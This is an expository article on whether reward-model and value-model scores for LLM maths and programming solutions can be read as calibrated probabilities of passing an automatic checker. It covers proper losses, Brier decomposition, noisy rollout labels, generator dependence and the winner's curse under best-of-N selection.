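# Calibration of learned value estimates as predicted probabilities of verified success

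## What a learned success probability is

A learned success probability is a trained model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a large language model's solution to a mathematics or programming problem will pass an automatic check. The trained model can make this estimate for a problem or for a partly written solution. Developers use these scores to choose among solutions and to guide a search as solutions are being written. Some also treat the score as a probability and use it to decide how much computation to use. That interpretation is right only if the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the attempts that receive a score of 0.7 pass.

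### Two problems and their checkers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes this sample from its collection of grade-school questions: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. A checker for this problem tests only the final number in an attempt, passing it if that number is 6 and failing it otherwise.

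Suppose a coding problem asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The checker runs the function on several hidden test lists and passes the attempt only if every output is right. A natural first try sorts the list and takes the second element from the top. This works on [3, 9, 4] but returns 5 instead of 3 on [5, 5, 3], so a single test with a repeated maximum would fail it, even though the code looks correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which studies a 27-billion-parameter model that judges answers by reading them, reports that the model has trouble with code because it cannot detect such edge cases without running the program.

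The language model that writes the attempts is the generator. It picks each token at random from a distribution, so it writes a different solution each time, and some pass while others fail. A prefix is the problem plus any part of a solution written so far, such as Beth's problem and the line about eight dozen. A rollout is one completion sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. If five of eight rollouts from that prefix pass, the estimated chance of success from there is 5/8. The model that writes the rollouts is commonly called the "completer", as in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), and it need not be the model that wrote the prefix.

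### Three scorers and their labels

Running rollouts for every estimate takes a lot of compute, so researchers train a model to predict the result. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first widely copied design. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 family model to generate solutions to their problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution is correct. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest, which improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

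The verifier is what the field now calls an outcome reward model, because it learns from one final verdict per solution. Cobbe and colleagues trained it to predict that verdict after every token, so partway through a solution it is in effect estimating how solutions that begin this way tend to end. They note that it can be viewed as a "token-level value function". Even this early model therefore scored unfinished solutions as well as finished ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) remarks that later papers have used "outcome reward model" in several ways, so a model's training labels are a better guide to what its scores mean than its name is.

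Process reward models score each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of solutions to MATH, a harder problem set, as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step. The training set holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The resulting scorer, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. To save human effort, the labellers were mostly shown solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes good steps rarer in the training set than in the generator's ordinary output, or at least distributes them differently.

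A process reward model also needs a rule for combining step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to get the probability that every step is correct, while others use the lowest score. If each step of a ten-step solution scores 0.95, multiplying gives 0.60 and taking the minimum gives 0.95. The choice may not matter much for ranking solutions of similar length, but at most one of these numbers can be the correct probability that the solution passes.

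*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced costly human labels with rollouts. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. For each step in a solution, a 7-billion-parameter completer writes eight continuations and the checker grades them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn these grades into a label. If K out of N rollouts pass, the soft label is K/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout passes and 0 otherwise. For example, two passes out of eight give a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1.

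Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because these fit a standard language-modelling pipeline. If 20% of rollouts from a prefix pass, the chance that at least one of eight passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83, so a scorer that learned the hard labels perfectly would output 0.83 for that prefix. Its scores would rank prefixes well, but this one would be about four times the actual success probability.

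A model trained to predict soft labels is a value model, which estimates the chance of success directly. Training one doesn't require several rollouts per prefix, or solutions divided into steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kaiwen Wang, Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cut long solutions at random points, had one fixed 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each of them, and used the single verdict on each completion as the label. With 2.5 million such completions, the scorer is trained on enough similar prefixes to learn a frequency from pass-or-fail verdicts. The training data excluded the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 completions failed. Some of those problems were unanswerable, but others were just too hard, so the scorer had little chance to learn to recognize hopeless problems.

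| Scorer | Label | What a perfectly trained score would be |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | The checker's verdict on a finished solution | Chance that this solution passes |
| Process reward model, human labels | A person's judgement of each step | Chance that this step is correct |
| Value model, soft labels or single verdicts | Share of rollouts that pass, or the result of one | Chance that a completion from here passes |
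| Process reward model, hard rollout labels | Whether any of N rollouts passes | Chance that at least one of N completions passes |

### Success probability

The quantity in the third row has a formal definition:

p = Pr(pass | problem, prefix, generator).

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability as the probability that continuing a partial solution with a given language model leads to a correct final answer. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same definition. In reinforcement learning terms, this probability is the value of a state when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) also treats it as a state value, and notes that the average reward over rollouts is an unbiased estimate of it.

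The share of rollouts that pass, K out of N, is an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the success probability. If the true probability is 0.5, eight rollouts give exactly four passes only 27% of the time, and K/N has a standard deviation of about 0.18. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to training methods that treat this share as the true probability. They instead train their scorer on the counts K and N, so that it can output both an estimate and a measure of how far to trust it.

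The generator in the definition is easy to overlook. A half-finished solution has no chance of success in itself; it has one for a particular model that will continue it, with particular settings. Kaiwen Wang and colleagues count a completion that exceeds the length limit as a failure, so a longer limit would raise the success probability of the same prefix. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the generator into their notation and split a scorer's error into two parts:

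score − p(new generator) = [score − p(labelling generator)] + [p(labelling generator) − p(new generator)].

Suppose a strong model completes a prefix correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. A scorer trained on labels from the strong model gives the prefix 0.85. This estimate is 0.05 too low for the strong model but 0.45 too high for the weak one. More labels from the strong model would not reduce the error for the weak one.

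People often take one of three other quantities for success probability. One is the correctness of the latest step. If an attempt at Beth's problem says that eight dozen is 80, the step is wrong, but the generator may notice and recover. A flawless first line on a very hard problem may have almost no chance of leading anywhere. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the two targets call for different models, and their experiments with Qwen math models back this up. On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, a scorer trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples reached 56.5 out of 100, against 40.1 for one trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples. When the job was to choose the best of eight finished solutions, the rollout labels came out slightly ahead, at 65.9% average accuracy against 64.9%.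 The second gap is small enough that I wouldn't

 build anything on it, but the first is large.

A learned success probability predicts whether the checker will accept an answer, which can differ from whether the answer is true. Cobbe and colleagues print a second sample problem, in which Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, for a total of 22, so 14 are left. The reference solution adds a stray 3 to the total and gives 11. A checker that relies on this solution rejects 14 and accepts 11, and a well-trained scorer would learn to predict those verdicts. Such cases are unusual, since Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. The checker also accepts solutions that reach the stored answer by flawed reasoning.

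The last of them is preference. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or a rule has marked one as better. In the usual design, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so a score of 2.3 alone can't be used to infer how likely an answer is to pass. This holds even when the "better" answer in every pair is the correct one, as in a comparison model that Kaiwen Wang and colleagues trained on their own data.

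A deterministic checker will either pass or fail a finished solution, and the generator adds no further randomness, so a score of 0.7 reflects only the scorer's uncertainty about the verdict. For a prefix, part of the uncertainty comes from the generator, because some continuations of the same prefix will pass and others will fail. One can test calibration in both cases by comparing scores with observed pass rates.

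### Calibration on ten cases

Suppose a scorer has rated ten attempts and the checker has graded them. Sorting them by score into a low, a middle and a high group gives a small reliability table:

| Group | Scores and verdicts | Mean score | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 fail, 0.3 fail | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.4 fail, 0.5 pass, 0.6 fail, 0.7 fail | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
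| High | 0.8 fail, 0.9 pass, 0.9 pass, 0.9 pass | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The scores are too high in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean score and pass rate, weighted by each group's share of cases. Here it is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.21. A plot of pass rate against mean score is called a reliability diagram. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) traces it to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

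The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), with no grouping. Lower values are better. The six failures contribute 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.75, and the four passes contribute 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28. Dividing the total of 2.03 by 10 gives a Brier score of 0.203.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four passes and six failures make 24 pairs. The three passes at 0.9 each outscore all six failures, and the pass at 0.5 outscores three, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

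Now replace every score by its square, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. The order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But with the same three groups the ECE falls from 0.21 to 0.043, and the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.148. The scorer ranked well all along and its numbers were merely too high. (Squaring works here because the example makes it work; an honest correction has to be fitted on some cases and tested on others.)

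A scorer can also be well calibrated but unable to tell one attempt from another. If it gives all ten cases 0.4, their overall pass rate, it is perfectly calibrated on this set, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Park and colleagues warn that measures based on grouping can reward this kind of collapse. The Brier score is less prone to this problem. It is 0.24 for the constant scorer, worse than the 0.203 for the overconfident one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses the Brier score because it rewards probabilities that are both calibrated and informative. However, a Brier score of 0.2 doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

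Calibration can also get worse during training even as accuracy improves. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this in classifiers.

### Choosing and searching by score

Cobbe and colleagues used best-of-N, in which the generator writes N complete solutions, the scorer rates each one, and the system returns the highest-rated one. More samples help only as long as the scorer rates good solutions above bad ones. In their experiments with a 6-billion-parameter verifier as the scorer, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

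Beam search applies the scores before the solutions are complete. The system holds K partial solutions, and the generator writes M possible next steps for each. The scorer rates all K × M extended prefixes, and the system keeps the best K and repeats the process until the solutions are complete. With K = 4 and M = 4, it compares 16 prefixes and discards 12 in every round. Kaiwen Wang and colleagues extend their solutions in blocks of up to 4,096 tokens instead of steps, then choose the answer by a vote over the finished solutions, weighted by their scores.

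Choosing the top candidate, or the top K, requires only a ranking. Park and colleagues point out that any transformation that preserves the order of the true success probabilities leaves these choices unchanged, even if it badly distorts their values. A developer who only uses best-of-N therefore doesn't need calibrated estimates.

### Decisions that need a probability

A system needs calibrated probabilities when it has to decide how much to do. Suppose it should draw enough independent samples for a problem to have a 95% chance of at least one pass. If each sample passes with probability p, then n samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The system needs five samples at p = 0.5 and 29 at p = 0.1. If the predicted probability is 0.5 but the true one is 0.1, the system stops after five samples with only a 41% chance of a pass among them, and ranking those five would not reveal the mistake.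 Park and colleagues found that such overestimates are common in the models they examined, so they correct the scores before using them to set budgets.

The same problem arises when a system decides whether to stop a run early. Li and colleagues draw solutions in batches and stop once the top candidate's score minus its uncertainty margin exceeds every other candidate's score plus its margin. Otherwise, the system returns to an uncertain prefix and uses more computation there. The rule depends on the gaps between scores and the width of the margins, so a distortion of the scores could make it stop too soon even if the ranking stayed the same.

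Abandoning a prefix makes sense when its success probability is too low to justify the computation needed to finish it. If a pass is worth 20 times as much as that computation, continuing is worthwhile whenever the success probability exceeds 0.05. A scorer that never goes below 0.1 would never abandon a hopeless attempt, even if it correctly ranked all such attempts at the bottom.

A system can also decline to answer. Someone who wants at least 80% of the answers to pass might tell it to say "I don't know" whenever the best score is below 0.8. That rule lets through four of the ten attempts in the table, and three of those four pass.

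## What the mathematics guarantees and what it does not

A rule such as "answer only when the score is above 0.8" works as intended only if training on pass-or-fail labels has produced scores that are probabilities. There is good mathematical reason to expect the usual training losses to do this, but only under certain conditions. Even when training achieves calibration, some common uses of the scores break it.

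### Losses that favour the true probability

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general characterization in 1956 and mentions applications in meteorology, economics and psychology by the 1970s. Machine learning uses the same rules as losses, so lower scores are better.

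Squared error is strictly proper. If a prefix passes with probability p and the scorer outputs s, the loss is (1 − s)² after a pass and s² after a failure. On average this comes to

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the model gives it a score s, the expected squared error is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on s, so the loss is lowest at s = p. The expected cross-entropy is −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s, (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at s = p. With p = 0.3, a score of 0.3 gives an expected squared error of 0.21 and an expected cross-entropy of 0.611, while a score of 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0.693.

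Some sensible-looking losses are not minimized by predicting the true probability. If a prefix has a 0.3 probability of success, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a score of 0.3 but only 0.30 for a score of 0. A model trained on absolute error would therefore learn to output 0 for any prefix that fails more often than it passes.

Soft labels keep the same target. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so averaging over possible rollouts replaces K/N, the fraction that succeed, with the success probability p. In squared error, the noise in K/N adds a constant that does not depend on the prediction. By this derivation, cross-entropy targets the mean success probability exactly, although Park and colleagues say in a footnote that it does so only approximately. The target is also the same for one rollout per prefix as for eight, though one rollout gives a noisier label.

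These guarantees assume an ideal scorer. A real scorer can't tell many prefixes apart, and the best it can do is give them all a score equal to their average success probability. That average depends on the mix of prefixes. If half of the indistinguishable prefixes in training pass with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, a score of 0.5 minimises the loss. On a harder set where 90% of them pass with probability 0.2, the pass rate at that score is 0.26, so a score that was optimal in training is almost twice the true rate.

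The model must also be flexible enough for minimizing the loss to produce calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single input x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true share of positives is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy predicts 0.75 at about x = 0.76, where only half the cases are positive. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

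Their paper also shows that, under a strictly proper loss, a scorer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its scores can lower the expected loss. If only 60% of the cases scored 0.9 pass, for example, replacing 0.9 with 0.6 lowers the expected squared error on those cases by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. If no replacement lowers the loss at any score, every score already equals the pass rate of the cases that received it.

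This is a much weaker requirement than being the best possible scorer, and it may explain why some large networks are well calibrated. A network can represent a simple correction to its own output with a few more layers, so a well-trained one has probably already learned any such correction that would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues present this argument as a heuristic. It applies to the loss on new cases, so a network that has memorized a small training set can have almost no training loss left to remove and still be badly calibrated on new problems. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link between near-optimal loss and near-calibration to more than two outcomes, which would cover a scorer that predicts how many of eight rollouts will pass.

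Hard rollout labels cause a different problem, since a proper loss trains the scorer to predict the chance that at least one of N rollouts passes, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight rollouts, the target is 0.996 for a prefix at p = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 for one at p = 0.9, so targets across the whole upper half of the scale differ by at most 0.004.

Solving for p undoes this if all prefixes with the same score have the same success probability, but not if their probabilities differ. For example, suppose a group of prefixes all receive the same score, but half have no chance of passing and half pass with probability 0.5. Their mean success probability is 0.25 and their mean hard label is 0.498. Solving 1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.498 gives p = 0.08, about a third of the true mean, while the uncorrected score was about twice the true mean.

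### One prefix, two generators

The formulas above contain a single p, but a prefix has a different p for each generator that might continue it. Suppose a prefix has a 0.2 probability of passing under generator A and 0.8 under generator B. A scorer that takes only the problem and the prefix as input must give the same number for both. That number's distances from 0.2 and 0.8 add up to at least 0.6, so it is off by at least 0.3 for at least one generator. In general, the larger error is at least half the gap between the two success probabilities, and the mean squared error over the two generators is at least a quarter of the squared gap, which is 0.09 here.

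Training on rollouts from both generators doesn't solve this problem. With equal shares, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.5, which is calibrated for the mixture but 0.3 too high for A and 0.3 too low for B. A reliability diagram of the pooled data could look perfect even though the scores would mislead a user of either model. Park and colleagues give this missing input as one reason it is "perhaps unsurprising" that process reward models are miscalibrated.

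A separate correction for each generator would be enough if each generator's success probability were a fixed function of the score. But the correct ranking of prefixes can also differ between generators. For example, a second prefix that passes at 0.4 under both generators would be better than the first under A and worse under B. No rescaling of a shared score can rank the two prefixes correctly for both generators. A scorer would need some information about the generator, such as its name, a few of its past results or training on its rollouts alone.

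A prefix contains clues about the model that wrote it, such as its style and typical mistakes, and a scorer may learn to use them. These clues help when the same model continues the solution, but they point to the wrong generator when a weaker model starts it and a stronger one finishes it. The generator's settings, such as temperature and length limit, usually leave even fewer traces in the text.

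Unless it is perfect, a scorer of finished solutions still needs information about the generator to be calibrated, even though the verdict no longer depends on future tokens. Suppose a scorer can detect only whether a solution looks clean, and that 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones do. If a generator is right 80% of the time, 92% of its clean-looking solutions pass. If it is right 20% of the time, only 43% of them do. A clean-looking solution should therefore get a score of 0.92 if it came from the first generator and 0.43 if it came from the second.

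### Splitting the Brier score

A single loss figure mixes up several kinds of error, and some of them are much easier to repair than others. To separate them, sort the cases into groups that share exactly the same score. Let group k contain a fraction w of all cases, with score s and pass rate r, and let m be the pass rate over all groups. Within the group, the average squared error is

(s − r)² + r(1 − r),

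by the same algebra as before. The second part is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. Averaged over groups, it equals the total variance m(1 − m) minus the variance between groups. This gives

Brier score = Σ w(s − r)² − Σ w(r − m)² + m(1 − m).

The three terms are the calibration error, the resolution and the outcome variance. Resolution measures how far the groups' pass rates differ from the overall rate, and it has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. The outcome variance depends on the cases and the generator, not on the scorer, so a better scorer cannot reduce it.

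Suppose the scorer gives 0.8 to 50 of 100 attempts, of which 30 pass, and 0.4 to the other 50, of which 10 pass. Its scores are 0.2 too high in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. The group pass rates, 0.6 and 0.2, each differ by 0.2 from the overall rate of 0.4, so the resolution is also 0.04. The variance of the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.24.

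| Scores given to the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The overconfident scorer and the constant one tie, but the overconfident scorer's scores contain information about the attempts, and correcting two numbers turns it into the scorer in the last row. Refitting removes calibration error but can't create resolution, so it can't do the same for the constant scorer, which gives every attempt the same score.

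Binning makes the split approximate because scores can vary within a bin. For the ten attempts in the earlier reliability table, the three terms give 0.050 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.200, while the actual Brier score is 0.203.

Even a scorer that gives each prefix its exact pass probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p) against single verdicts. If every prefix in a set passes half the time, no scorer can average below 0.25. On a contest set where 1% of attempts pass, giving every attempt a score of 0.01 yields a Brier score of 0.0099 and requires no information about the problems. So a low Brier score on a very hard set is weak evidence of a good scorer unless it comes with the Brier score of the best constant prediction.

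### Picking the highest score

Calibration holds on average over a pool of cases, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of N attempts doesn't draw its answers from that pool at random, so the scores of the answers it picks can be badly miscalibrated. For example, suppose a generator always solves half of the problems in a set and never solves the other half. The scorer rates each attempt independently. It gives an attempt at a solvable problem 0.9 with probability 0.9, and 0.1 otherwise. It gives an attempt at an unsolvable problem 0.9 with probability 0.1, and 0.1 otherwise.

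This scorer is perfectly calibrated over the whole pool, because 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 pass, as do 10% of those it scores at 0.1. If the system draws 64 attempts at each problem and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that an unsolvable problem gets no attempt scored at 0.9 is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The selected answer therefore has a score of 0.9 on nearly every problem, and half of these answers are wrong.

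| Attempts per problem | Problems with a top score of 0.9 | Pass rate of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 59% | 84% |
| 4 | 67% | 74% |
| 8 | 78% | 64% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a closely related effect in decision analysis. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the recommended option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so its true value tends to be lower than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case, in which every option has a true value of zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten is 1.54.

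The proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces figures that a simulation error had made too small. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22, even though the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time.

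Rollout shares are subject to this curse. If 64 prefixes all have a success probability of 0.5 and a system estimates each from eight rollouts, the highest share will be about 0.89 on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which deals with models that propose and test changes to themselves, gives the overstatement of the winner's gain, relative to fresh test data, as (1 − h²)σκ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, and h² is the share of a measured lead that is real. With ten candidates and half of each lead due to noise, the winner's measured gain is 0.77σ too high.

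The curse and the 64-attempt example differ in one assumption. Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates for a given true value average to that value. Calibration instead requires that the true values for a given estimate average to that estimate. The difference matters even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change whose true effect is −e, measured with unbiased normal noise of standard deviation e. If a system accepts the change only when the measured effect is above zero, the accepted measurements are too high by 1.53e on average. A calibrated score avoids this bias. If a system keeps every attempt in the pool that scores 0.9, 90% of them pass, because calibration is defined separately at each score.

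What breaks it is the comparison with other attempts at the same problem. A top score of 0.9 among 64 attempts means something different from a score of 0.9 on a single attempt, and the scorer's output ignores the other 63. Calibration survives the choice in two cases:

- The score already takes into account everything that the choice depends on, including the other candidates' scores. If each score equals the chance of a pass given all 64 scores, then so does the score of whichever attempt the system picks.
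- The other scores carry no further information about the chosen attempt. If the 64 attempts come from 64 unrelated problems, drawn independently from the pool, the one with the highest score still passes 90% of the time when that score is 0.9.

An exact scorer, which outputs the true success probability of every attempt, satisfies the first condition. In the example, a scorer that used all 64 scores together would also satisfy it. Taking the maximum discards the number of 0.9 scores, which is strong evidence of whether the problem is solvable. A solvable problem gets about 58 scores of 0.9 and an unsolvable one about 6. If k of the 64 scores are 0.9, the odds that the problem is solvable are 9²ᵏ⁻⁶⁴ to 1, so even 34 of them give odds of more than 6,000 to 1.

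Correlated errors can help keep the maximum score calibrated. If the scorer drew one score for each problem and gave it to all 64 attempts, the maximum would equal that score and would still be calibrated. Smith and Winkler make the same point about estimates that share a common error, since less individual error is then left to inflate the highest one.

The option with the highest estimate can still be a good choice when that estimate is wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, separates the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from the loss caused by missing the best option. In the 64-attempt example, the gap is 0.4, but best-of-N loses nothing because all attempts at a problem pass or fail together. However, a rule that answers only when the highest estimate exceeds 0.8 would accept almost every wrong answer.

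Search adds a further risk because it selects for unusual cases. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the option it rates highest is worth nothing. The model's errors occur where data are sparse, and optimizing over its predictions selects options from that region. The construction is stylized, but a beam search that repeatedly keeps the top 4 of 16 prefixes may well reach text unlike anything in the scorer's training set.

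Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation before choosing. Ben-Haim objects that the probability distributions this requires must also be estimated. A more direct check is to run fresh rollouts from the chosen prefix, since the share that pass is an unbiased estimate of that prefix's probability of success. This doesn't show whether a better prefix was available. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) states that when the distributions are unknown, no unbiased estimator exists for the highest of several expected values.

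### Noise in the yardstick

Testing a scorer of prefixes means comparing it with rollout shares, which are themselves uncertain. With N rollouts, the share K/N has variance p(1 − p)/N. At p = 0.5 and N = 8 that is 0.031, the square of the standard deviation of 0.18 mentioned earlier. The expected squared gap between a score and the share is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)/N,

so even a perfect scorer gets 0.031 on such prefixes. Prefixes near 0 or 1 add much less: at p = 0.1 the floor is 0.011. Park and colleagues use eight rollouts per prefix, and the dataset that Li and colleagues train on has 16, which halves the floor. A Brier score against single verdicts has a floor eight times as high as one against eight-rollout shares, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.

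One can estimate the floor from the same rollouts and subtract it. For each prefix, the estimate is s(1 − s)/(N − 1), where s is the share of the N rollouts that pass. On average this equals p(1 − p)/N. Four passes out of eight give 0.25/7 = 0.036, and zero or eight passes give 0. Subtracting the mean of these estimates across prefixes from the measured mean squared error gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error against the true success probabilities.

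Noise also matters for training, though less than one might conclude from Li and colleagues' objection to K/N as a target. Cross-entropy against K/N equals the negative log-likelihood of the count under a binomial model, divided by N, apart from a constant, so it uses the same information about the success probability as their training on counts. Their method adds a second output, the concentration, which measures how tightly the model's distribution over success probabilities is clustered around its estimate. Learning the concentration requires repeated rollouts from each prefix, because with only one the likelihood is the same for every concentration.

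This noise affects quantiles but not the mean. Park and colleagues also train their scorer to output a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, because a system that sets budgets needs a cautious estimate. But their targets are rollout shares, so if every prefix in a group has a success probability of exactly 0.5, the 10th percentile of eight-rollout shares is still 0.25, purely because of sampling noise. They acknowledge the noise in a footnote and note that more rollouts would reduce it. This error is at least on the safe side, since a lower bound that is too low leads to more samples.

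Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward because it adds up absolute gaps between predicted probabilities and pass rates, so noise in the pass rates doesn't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated group of n verdicts with pass rate r, the expected gap is roughly 0.8 × √(r(1 − r)/n). With 200 verdicts in ten equal groups spread across the scale, a perfectly calibrated scorer would have an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 verdicts, this falls to about 0.02. A reported ECE of 0.05 could therefore reflect real miscalibration or just a small test set.

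Wider groups reduce this bias but introduce an opposite one. Suppose half the items in a group score 0.42 and pass 58% of the time, while the other half score 0.58 and pass 42% of the time. The group's average score and pass rate are both 0.5, so the errors cancel and the measured gap is zero.

Several corrections are available:

- Simulate a perfect scorer. Draw artificial outcomes using the scores themselves as probabilities, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. An observed ECE inside the simulated range is no evidence of miscalibration.
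- Use squared gaps and subtract the noise. In a group of 20 with a mean score of 0.6 and a pass rate of 0.7, the squared gap is 0.010. The estimated noise is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011, so nothing is left.
- Fit a correction on half of the problems and see whether it lowers the loss on the other half. This applies the condition that Błasiok and colleagues proved, and needs no groups if the correction is a smooth curve.
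- Use a measure without groups. Błasiok and colleagues recommend smooth calibration error, which looks for the smooth function of the score that correlates best with the scorer's errors.

Smooth calibration error also avoids the sudden jumps that ECE can make when scores change slightly. If half the problems in a set are always solved, half are never solved, and every attempt is scored 0.5, both measures are zero. If the scores then move to 0.501 for the solvable problems and 0.499 for the others, an ECE with a separate group for each score rises to 0.499. The smooth measure rises to about 0.0005, which is much closer to the 0.001 change in each score.

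None of these corrections creates more independent data. Park and colleagues sample eight solutions to each problem and run rollouts from every step, so 60 contest problems yield thousands of prefixes. But prefixes from the same problem tend to be similar in difficulty. Resampling whole problems instead of individual prefixes gives a more realistic error bar, which will often be wide with only 60 problems.

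### What only measurement can settle

Błasiok and colleagues prove a condition for calibration, but their proof does not show whether a particular value model meets it. They note that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated and more recent ones are well calibrated, although both minimized proper losses. They attribute the earlier classifiers' poor calibration to memorization of small training sets. A value model trained on millions of rollouts from a few thousand problems could resemble either generation, depending on whether the number of rollouts or the number of problems matters more.

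The probability of success from a given prefix depends on which model generates the rest. If a value estimator gives the same estimate for two generators, its error for at least one of them is at least half the difference between their success probabilities. This minimum error is a harmless 0.01 if the probabilities differ by 0.02, but a serious 0.3 if they differ by 0.6. The mathematics does not determine how large the difference is for real models and prefixes.

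The effect of selection is the hardest to predict. With the same pooled calibration, the pass rate at a top score of 0.9 can stay at 90% or fall to 50%, depending on how strongly the scorer's errors are correlated across attempts at the same problem. A pooled reliability diagram does not show this correlation. Measuring the effect requires graded attempts that are still grouped by problem, with the pass rate computed on the answers the system picks.

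## Process model scores compared with repeated completions

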